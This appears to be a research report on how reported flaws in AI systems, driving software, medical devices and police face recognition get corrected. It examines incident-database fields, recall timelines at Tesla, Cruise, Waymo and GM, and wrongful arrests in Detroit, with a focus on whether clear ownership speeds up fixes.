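A working version of the standard form appeared in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a website that turns answers to up to 30 questions, six of them required, into a report that many organisations can read. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre had first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found they asked for different information and rarely passed reports on. A researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen companies about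 one flaw. FLARE-AI preselects the likely recipients, and CERT/CC can then review the report and coordinate the response. At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

Sending a report to more companies should speed up the fix for some flaws but not others. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company has to protect its own. If the fault is in one supplier's model and five companies have built that model into products, sending the report to all five recreates the volunteer's dilemma, because any of them could press the supplier and each may wait for another to do it. A coordinator can prevent this by naming the company that must act first.

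Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would also publish the time to fix for each model. Judging by Project Zero's log, the clearinghouse should record both when the developer has a fix for a flaw and when that fix reaches the products people use.

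## What AI incident databases show about responses

Most AI failures that hurt someone become public through a news story or a lawsuit rather than a researcher's private report. Several databases collect these stories. They cover every kind of AI system and often name the organisations that built and ran it, but none routinely records when the failure was fixed. This makes it hard to use them to compare how quickly failures with and without a clear owner are fixed.

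### How a news story becomes an entry

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Aviation had become safer by studying its accidents, while AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or company statement to the database through a web form. An editor checks whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm, or nearly did, then attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one.

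The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what editors enter for each incident: a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the alleged developer and deployer, whoever was harmed, and the systems involved. The guide defines "deployer" broadly enough to include scammers as well as employers and police forces.

The AI Incident Database has a field for the date of an incident but none for the date of its correction. Editors enter the day of the event or of the first harm, or the date of a lawsuit or article if necessary. An editor who learns that a company later fixed the fault can say so in an optional free-text note. Some outcomes appear in the description instead. For example, the entry on San Francisco's lawsuit against 16 deepfake pornography websites records that 11 had shut down by March 2025, but not when each one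 closed.

The AI Incident Database once had something close to the missing field. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, found that its fields included a beginning date and an ending date. Both belonged to a set of extra labels designed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the database shows severity ratings from that set for only 99 incidents.

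The date an incident ended can also be hard to determine. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the example of Dutch families wrongly accused of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children had gone into foster care. The day the authorities stopped using the algorithm should be easier to establish than the day the harm ended, and is more useful for measuring repair.

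Since the start of 2023, editors have also tagged some of the attached articles as responses. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* limited the term to official public statements from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. The broader October 2026 guide counts any concrete action that anyone takes because of the incident, including containing it, correcting it, suing over it or imposing a fine. The tag therefore puts mitigation and correction in the same category as lawsuits. The date on a tagged article is its publication date, which may be weeks after the action.

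### The OECD, AIAAIC and MIT collections

Three other well-known collections have the same gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is an independent repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity.

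| Collection | Where entries come from | What it holds on responses | Field for date of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Articles tagged as responses | None, only optional notes |
| OECD AIM | News articles, grouped into incidents | Mitigation actions | None listed |
| AIAAIC | Public sources, selected by hand | A "responses" attribute | None listed |
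| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | None listed | None listed |

The entries for AIM and AIAAIC are based on descriptions by Popchanovska and colleagues and in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* also introduces a newer collection of AI agent failures. Its fields cover the agent's architecture, the mechanism of the failure and the outcome, and they don't include a correction date either.

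AIM is by far the largest database, with 9,218 incidents in spring 2026, but it is the hardest to use for tracing a failure to its fix. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AIM groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same incident can become a separate entry. A failure in March and its repair in June could therefore appear in two unconnected records.

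### Who responds, and how

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the responses in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known, then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response.

The paper is inconsistent about how many responses there were. It gives 163 tagged reports in several places, but in one it says that "5 out of the 64" were official. The correct figure must be 163, because the paper also says that 97% of tagged responses failed the database's own definition, which matches five official responses out of 163, whereas five out of 64 would leave 92%. The responses were very unevenly spread, with 25 incidents having one each and a single incident having 28.

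One official response was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a robot maker's report after its security robot collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. In a third, Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical pictures and said it was working on a fix. Richards and colleagues found that these responses promised improvement without explaining what the companies had learned or would do differently.

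In some of the other tagged reports, a company answered a journalist's question, often by blaming somebody else. After researchers found that a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, said that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. These are examples of diffuse responsibility, but they don't show how long it delayed corrections.

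The remaining responses came from people who had no control over the system, such as victims and legislators. Editors tagged 21 responses to one case, in which fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school. Parents organised meetings, police investigated, and state and federal politicians proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues class both the developer and the deployer as unknown.

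The share of incidents that get a response depends heavily on what counts as a response. Only 5% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues examined had a tagged response. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to search 1,200 entries from the same database for any reported reaction, including investigations and lawsuits, and found at least one in 95% of them.

### Does a known owner respond less?

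The developer and deployer were the same organisation in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Both were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and in 29% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely, and may make it less likely. This seems to contradict the theory that an organisation with sole responsibility acts sooner because it doesn't have to wait for others.

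Converting the percentages back into approximate numbers of incidents gives a different picture:

| Developer and deployer | All incidents | With a tagged response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organisation | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Both unknown | 90 | 14 | 15% |
| All other cases | 439 | 18 | 4% |

Incidents with a single known owner got a tagged response about as often as those with two different owners or only one known party. The original gap, 45% against 33%, comes entirely from incidents in which both parties were unknown. The tagged responses to those incidents came from other people, since an unidentified company can't issue an official statement. Without these incidents, single owners account for 50% of incidents and 47% of responses. Even the original gap would arise by chance roughly one time in ten in a sample of 48.

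"Unknown" also doesn't mean that ownership was unclear. About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, many of them shared anonymously. The missing deployer in those cases is a scammer or a bully, who would not have fixed anything if identified. If a hiring tool failed and its vendor and customer each expected the other to repair it, the incident would be recorded with both parties known.

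The labels are also uncertain. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker listed the developer as unknown in almost half of incidents. Richards and colleagues found that both parties were known in 71.5% of incidents, so by their count the developer was unknown in at most 28.5%. The two analyses cover different periods and may have treated vague labels differently.

Public responses are also an unreliable sign of whether a problem was fixed. A company can repair a model without telling anyone, and Popchanovska and colleagues point out that engineering work rarely reaches the news, whereas lawsuits and fines often do. A company can also announce a remedy that doesn't last. After errors in many of its AI-written articles, the technology site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

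News coverage also determines which failures enter the database. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and almost all submissions are in English. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. Such a search would miss a brief report of a correction six months later.

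One comparison in the paper does suggest that companies respond more often when ownership is clear. Richards and colleagues found responses from large technology companies that ran their own language models, but none from these companies when another business had built their model into a product. There is an exception, though, as the paper's appendix lists Microsoft's blog posts about its Bing chatbot as a response to an incident with a separate developer and deployer.

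Another comparison suggests that a company's response can depend more on who was harmed than on who was responsible. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay abused its users, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Microsoft clearly owned both systems, but an organisation can probably put more pressure on it than scattered users can. These are only two incidents, and the database doesn't show how soon Microsoft corrected either system.

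### What companies know and don't publish

Companies already hold much of the missing information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have full access to their own systems and records but little incentive to share what they find. McGregor writes that companies and governments have not contributed their own incident data in the way he had hoped eight years earlier.

He blames product liability, because a court could order a company to hand over its written accounts of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave gave much the same reason for companies' silence about jailbreaks. The risk has grown, he argues, since a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026. Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which describe the same failures without using the word "harm". If these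 go through an ordinary ticketing system, they will normally have opening and closing dates.

McGregor proposes bringing companies' legal and engineering departments closer together. Companies would collect incidents internally, and their own lawyers would translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He is designing such a process with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

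McGregor's proposal could speed up fixes if complaints now stall because people are afraid to write them down, but it could also slow them, because every report would pass through one more department before reaching an engineer. He offers no data on either effect. The proposal would also do little for outside researchers, since its purpose is to let companies learn from failures without creating records that could be used against them.

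He recommends that governments start with security incidents, which are politically easier to collect. That is realistic, but security already has the best dated records of reports and fixes. Tracing how a biased hiring tool was reported and fixed would be no easier than it is now, unless laws made reporting such cases mandatory.

### The smallest useful record

A database could compare delays under different kinds of ownership if it held four dates and two names for each incident.

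| Field | Why it is needed | What the AI Incident Database has now |
|---|---|---|
| Date someone first told the developer or deployer | Starts the clock | The date of the harm, and the dates of articles |
| Date of mitigation | Shows when the harm stopped | Optional free text |
| Date of correction for everyone affected | Shows when the cause was gone | Optional free text |
| Date an editor last checked | Keeps unfixed failures in the count | Nothing |
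| Party or parties expected to make the fix | Shows whether there was one owner, several or none | Developer and deployer, who may not be the parties expected to fix it |
| Party that controlled the faulty part | Shows whether the expected owner could act | Nothing, unless the developer happens to be that party |

Editors would have to record who the expected owner was when the first report arrived, and allow "nobody" as an answer. Otherwise every corrected failure would seem to have had an owner from the start, because whoever eventually repaired it would look like the owner. In the invented case of the faulty résumé parser, the expected owners would be the employer and its vendor, while the party in control would be the parser firm. The existing developer and deployer fields could easily leave the parser firm out.

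The date of the last check matters because a blank correction date may mean either that the fault is still there or that nobody has looked since the first article. With the last-check date, a researcher could calculate the share of failures still uncorrected after, say, 90 days, and compare it between incidents with one expected owner and incidents with none.

These six fields would measure delay but not explain it, since failures without a clear owner may also be harder to diagnose. A seventh field, the date the report reached the party in control, would separate the time spent finding the owner from the time spent on the repair. Outsiders will seldom know that date, but an independent investigator might. In 2024, CSET recommended that the United States create an agency to investigate significant AI incidents and that every report include a standard set of information. The agenda McGregor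 brought to a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents at NIST, the US standards institute, also included common data fields.

Rechecking old incidents is now more practical than when the database began. An editor spending ten minutes on each would need about 270 hours to check 1,600 incidents once, and a language model could do much of the searching. Editors would still have to confirm what it found. In the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, a model labelled an entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer as a case of a company restricting its system. The restriction mentioned in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated tool that summarised the news.

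## Recalls of cars and medical devices

Recall filings contain many of the dates that AI incident databases leave out. A manufacturer that reports a safety defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must include a chronology of the events behind its decision, and NHTSA publishes the filing. The manufacturer writes the chronology, so it can choose what to emphasise. Recalls are still a useful test of how clear responsibility affects error correction, because the law specifies in advance which company has to act.

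### One company and several clocks

Under federal law, a carmaker is responsible for any safety defect in its vehicles, including defects in parts that a supplier made. If a supplier's brake sensor is defective, the carmaker must notify NHTSA and the cars' owners and provide a free remedy. The carmaker and the supplier can settle who pays for it later. A supplier that sold the same faulty part to several carmakers must also file a report, but this doesn't relieve the carmakers of their duty.

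The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places similar duties on the manufacturer of a finished medical device. Most device recalls are voluntary, so the manufacturer decides whether to start one and the FDA oversees it. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

| What starts the clock | Who must do what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A carmaker determines that a defect affects safety | Carmaker tells NHTSA | 5 working days |
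| The carmaker files that report | Carmaker writes to the cars' owners | 60 days |
| A device maker learns of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Device maker tells the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action |
| A hospital learns that a device may have caused a death or serious injury | Hospital tells the device maker, and also the FDA if someone died | 10 working days |
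| A device maker starts a correction or removal to reduce a health risk | Device maker tells the FDA | 10 working days |

None of these deadlines limits how long a company can take to decide that it has a defect. NHTSA holds that a carmaker's deadline also starts to run when the company should have recognised the defect, but somebody has to prove that afterwards. This is especially hard with machine learning, where a company can argue that a few errors are within the expected rate. Before Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, decided to recall software that let its cars drive past stopped school buses, its safety board looked at how often human drivers do the same.

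### Seven recalls of driving software

An interim restriction mitigates a defect, and a software update is meant to correct it. Confirming whether the update worked is a separate step that can take much longer.

| Recall | First known failure | Interim restriction | Software update | Recall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, driver assistance | January 2018 | None listed | From 12 December 2023 | Decided 5 December 2023 | More crashes, and a federal query in April 2024 |
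| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | 24–26 October 2023 | Promised before driverless cars returned | Filed 7 November 2023 | Driverless service never returned |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | None listed | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | Decided 1 May 2025 | Last listed collision on 11 December 2024 |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5–17 November 2025 | Decided 2 December 2025 | More violations, and a federal query in November 2026 |
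| Waymo, freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | April and 19 May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 | Decided 8 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | In development in May 2026 | Decided 24 April 2026 | Not yet known when Waymo filed |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | November 2026 | In development on 30 November 2026 | Filed 19 November 2026 | Too early to know |

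The recall date is a poor guide to the date of the fix. In the gates and chains case, Waymo declared the recall 126 days after every car had the new software, so using the recall date would overstate how long the correction took. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo was working on the problem before the agency began investigating in May 2024, and later declared the recall to meet its reporting obligations.

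### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autosteer keeps a car in its lane while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas using it had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The earliest was in January 2018. The agency escalated the investigation in June 2022, and from October 2023 it met with Tesla several times to discuss its tentative conclusions and a possible recall.

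Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December 2023, 844 days after the investigation opened, and expected to start sending out the update seven days later. Tesla was clearly the company responsible for the software, but it did not agree that the software was at fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company describes the driver as responsible for the vehicle's movement and states that it does not agree with the agency's analysis.

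The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to do so. It also reached cars quickly. Of the 2,031,220 cars in the recall, 94% had the remedy by the second quarter of 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). The share was 98.8% according to the NHTSA report for the end of 2025, which left 23,728 cars without the remedy after two years.

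Those shares include every car with the new software, whether or not its driver uses it. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, after further crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had released other, apparently related updates outside the recall. Fixing a defect outside a recall may help drivers just as quickly, but it leaves no public record of when the defect was corrected.

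### Cruise and the missing facts

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. On 7 November, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles. It had already updated the test cars that ran with a human supervisor, and it promised to update the others before they returned to driverless service.

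Mitigation therefore took more than three weeks, even though Cruise owned the software and could have stopped the fleet itself. Lawyers Cruise hired to review its conduct found that staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not clearly tell regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so nobody found out how well the correction worked in regular driverless service.

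### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has more control over its product than Tesla does because it owns all the recalled vehicles as well as the software. It doesn't have to persuade customers to install anything, and it can see how its cars behave.

The school bus fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted the movement of other road users. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on while children could still be crossing.

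NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Every car had the fix by 17 November, 56 days after the first case. That is fast for a fault that arose from the interaction of two features, partly because one company controlled both. But NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports, so outside pressure may also have sped up the decision.

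NHTSA's later involvement affected the recall more than the repair. On 24 November, the agency's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had developed a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had completed the update a week earlier, and it decided on a recall eight days after the email.

The Austin school district reported five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo installed the update in stages, so some of the cars involved may not yet have had all of it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined.

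In a January 2026 case with a different cause, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were out. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account from an investigation that is still continuing. Waymo was legally responsible for both the software and the assistant's work, but correcting the software had not prevented an assistant's wrong answer from causing the same failure.

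Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into Waymo's school bus incidents on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo said its fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

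The update may still have had an effect. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and almost 51 weeks between the end of the update and the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the update. If the true share were 60%, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. A comparison would also have to account for school holidays and the growth of Waymo's fleet. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). But citations depend on the police and can miss violations.

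### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

When Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, the company acted within a day or so but took much longer to find a lasting fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo's safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled planned closures.

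On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The next day, the committee again restricted freeway driving, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. A more senior safety board discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo's report is dated 12 June, and the first car received new software on 16 June (NHTSA, 2026).

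All the cars had the update by 29 June, 42 days after the seven-car incident. The restriction had kept the cars off the freeways for most of that time, so the slow correction mattered less. Waymo handled the flooding problem the same way. It restricted driving on 20 April, the day a car drove into a flooded stretch of road, but was still developing the final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. The agency told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

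Waymo's freeway correction did not keep its cars out of closed lanes. They entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the risk (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November. California barred the company from the state's freeways two days later. The state's regulator cited repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country.

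The October cases may have had a different technical cause from those in the spring, and the new recall also covers a newer version of the driving system, but these differences matter little to a construction worker. Waymo was responsible both times. In May it restricted its cars within a day, but in the autumn a regulator had to impose the broad restriction after weeks of incidents.

The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

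### AI-enabled medical devices

Research on medical device recalls covers far more products, but its dates are less useful. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

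The 43% measures how soon after authorisation a recall came, not how long the manufacturer took to act once it knew of a fault. An early recall could mean the device went on sale with too little testing, or that its maker noticed and admitted a problem quickly. The figure is also probably overstated because many of the devices were new. If a device was authorised in early 2024, any recall by the end of that year was necessarily an early one. Some of the recalls may also have nothing to do with a model, because an "AI-enabled device" can be a whole scanner.

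The FDA's recall database gives the dates a company started and ended each recall, but has no field for when the company first heard of the fault. Measuring how long the company took to admit a defect requires that date. The FDA's separate database of injury and malfunction reports could supply an approximate date if someone matched its reports to the recalls device by device.

### When a hospital has configured the model

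A hospital can often choose the threshold score at which a model raises an alarm, the patients it covers and the records it reads. Suppose a model that looks for strokes on brain scans starts missing them. If the cause is the model or a setting the manufacturer recommends, the manufacturer should start a recall that covers every hospital using the model. If one hospital has set the threshold too high, that hospital can lower it the same day, and a recall may be unnecessary.

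When software misses a stroke, nobody knows at first whether the cause is a defect or the hospital's settings, and recall law doesn't specify who must find out. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting other malfunctions is voluntary. If a doctor catches the stroke in time, the manufacturer may therefore never hear about the error. If ten hospitals each see one such case and suspect their own settings, the manufacturer may not learn that its product has a defect. Manufacturers can easily encourage that suspicion. The developer of a sepsis tool, for example, answered criticism by pointing out that customers could adjust the model.

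A hospital that changes a device enough to significantly alter its performance, safety or intended use can take on a manufacturer's duties. The European rule on substantial modification is similar, and both leave room for dispute. Many hospital prediction tools have never gone through FDA authorisation, so in practice their users depend on the contract with the vendor.

### Toys, where several companies must report

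US consumer product law requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers each to report a dangerous defect. This shared duty could create a volunteer's dilemma, in which each company leaves the reporting to another, but the law excuses a company only if it actually knows that the safety regulator has already been adequately informed.

Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) studied more than 500 US toy recalls from 1993 to 2008. They found that the time to recall varied with who issued the recall (a toy company, a distributor or a retailer), whether the fault lay in the design or the manufacturing, and whether the company acted before or after reports of harm.

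A company's place in the supply chain seems to matter, but the study can't show that shared responsibility causes delay. It measures delay from the date the toy first went on sale, which includes time when nobody knew of any fault. Companies in different places may also deal with different kinds of fault. A retailer that tests a delivery for lead paint will find a manufacturing fault early, whereas a design flaw may show up only after thousands of children have played with the toy. The study also leaves out dangerous toys that no company recalled.

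### General Motors and the ignition switch

The law made General Motors (GM) solely responsible for the ignition switch in its small cars, although a supplier, Delphi, made the part. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. In a report for GM's board that year, the lawyer Anton Valukas found that the company had failed to deal with the problem for more than 11 years.

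GM's engineers knew early on that cars were stalling. They classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue because drivers could still steer and brake. They did not realise that the airbags would fail. Committees considered several solutions in 2005 and adopted none, partly because of cost. GM advised dealers to tell customers to take heavy items off their key rings, which was a weak mitigation.

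In 2006, a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch but kept the old part number, so later investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer airbag failures. In 2013, an expert working for a family suing GM compared the old and new switches and exposed the change.

Valukas wrote that in the committees "No single person owned any decision". Employees described a "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that a problem was someone else's. GM's board commissioned the report from a law firm that had worked for the company, so its conclusions about who was not at fault call for more caution than its account of how slowly the company acted.

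Diffuse responsibility explains only part of the 11-year delay. The misunderstanding about airbags and the unchanged part number would have slowed a single owner too. Some committees also act quickly. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone, because it had the authority to do so.

### Before and after a company admits a defect

Making one company legally responsible for a product shortens part of the process of correcting a fault, because regulators can demand a remedy without first working out which supplier made the faulty part, and a carmaker cannot close a report by sending the customer to someone else. In the Tesla case, the update was due to start a week after the company agreed to a recall.

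The evidence for an effect before that point is much weaker. Tesla took 844 days to agree to a recall after the investigation opened, and GM took more than a decade to act. Waymo corrected some faults before it declared a recall, but its control of the software and the fleet explains that speed at least as well as its legal duty does. None of these cases includes a comparison with a similar company that had no such duty.

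GM's later actions suggest that pressure matters more than legal responsibility alone. In May 2014, the company agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty, for reporting the switch defect late. It re-examined other old problems and recalled about 30 million vehicles that year, although it had been just as responsible for those vehicles the year before.

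## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

US recall law makes one company responsible for a whole car, but no federal law does the same for a police face recognition match. Before officers arrest anyone, a match can involve a shop's camera, a vendor's software, a shared photo database, an analyst, a detective, a prosecutor and a judge. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Lawsuits have made records from several of these cases public.

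In a face recognition search, software compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a database of photographs and lists the faces that most resemble the one in the picture. It can produce a list even if the person is not in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong.

Releasing someone who was wrongly arrested mitigates the harm to that person. Correction means changing the practice that led to the arrest, which protects others from the same mistake. In any one case, the release and the correction can take very different amounts of time.

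### One match, eight officials

In January 2023, a man in Detroit reported an armed carjacking, and police looked for a woman he had met that day as a possible accomplice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how police came to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was not involved in the carjacking.

The detective in charge took stills of the woman from a petrol station's camera. They were not sharp, and a hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The police department's intelligence unit ran a search that produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed these down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. Another detective put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a lineup, and the victim picked it. Police had also arrested a man driving the stolen car, who looked at the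 woman's picture, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. Two days later the detective in charge asked for a warrant to arrest Woodruff, and a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. By then eight officials, including the detective in charge, had dealt with the case.

Officers arrested Woodruff on the morning of 16 February. The detective says she realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because the woman in the video was not. By her account, the detective told her superior but had no authority to disregard a valid warrant. She phoned the prosecutor's office but could not reach anyone. She told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home on bond that evening, and then to hospital with contractions.

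The next morning the detective reached the prosecutor, who said he would "update the case". On 27 February a different prosecutor told the court that he had no information about a dismissal. The charges ended on 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

Those 19 days are unusually clean evidence of delay caused by diffuse responsibility, because none of them was spent diagnosing the error. The detective knew about the error but could not correct it, and the people who could either did not know or did not act. Her conduct was inconsistent, however. When she applied for Woodruff's phone records on 18 February, she swore that she had probable cause and left out the pregnancy.

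The court found the detective not liable, since nothing showed that she had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. It did not decide whether the match had spoiled the lineup, because Woodruff's side had chosen not to argue the point. Woodruff's lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that he planned to appeal.

### Who relied on whom

Each party in such a chain has some way of stopping the error and somebody else to rely on.

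| Party | What it could check | Whom it tends to rely on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Camera owner | Whether the picture shows the face clearly | Police, to judge whether the picture is usable |
| Software vendor | Error rates for different groups and for poor pictures | Police, to treat results only as leads |
| Database holder | Who may search, and with what training | The officer who runs or requests the search |
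| Analyst | Whether the candidate really resembles the probe image | The detective, to investigate further |
| Detective | Where the suspect was, and what they look like now | The analyst's choice and the witness's memory |
| Prosecutor | Whether any evidence is independent of the match | The detective's account |
| Judge | How the police arrived at this name | The sworn request for a warrant |
| Jail | Whether investigators know the suspect is in custody | The prosecutor's office, to tell them |

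Most of this reliance is reasonable when each step is considered separately. An analyst can forward a doubtful match because a detective is supposed to check it, and the detective can trust the match because three people in the analyst's unit approved it. The judge sees only the detective's written account.

This reliance also makes it hard to work out afterwards who made the mistake. In a lawsuit over a man's arrest, the ACLU of Minnesota (2023) named the county's face recognition staff as "John/Jane Doe" because the plaintiff had been unable to find out who they were.

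### Detroit's slow clock

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a man who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for 30 hours, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, which describes his arrest as the first of this kind to be publicly reported. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest. In June 2020, after the press had reported the arrest, prosecutors said he could have his record expunged.

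According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on face recognition when police ran that search. In September 2019 Detroit adopted one that limited future searches to violent crimes and home invasions but did nothing about bad leads already in the files. The search behind Williams's arrest was six months old by then, and nobody withdrew the lead it had produced.

Williams's case did not stop the practice either. Police arrested Woodruff about three years and one month after they arrested Williams. A third person, Michael Oliver, was wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match in 2019 and received $110,000 from the city in 2024, according to Kamani (2026) in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

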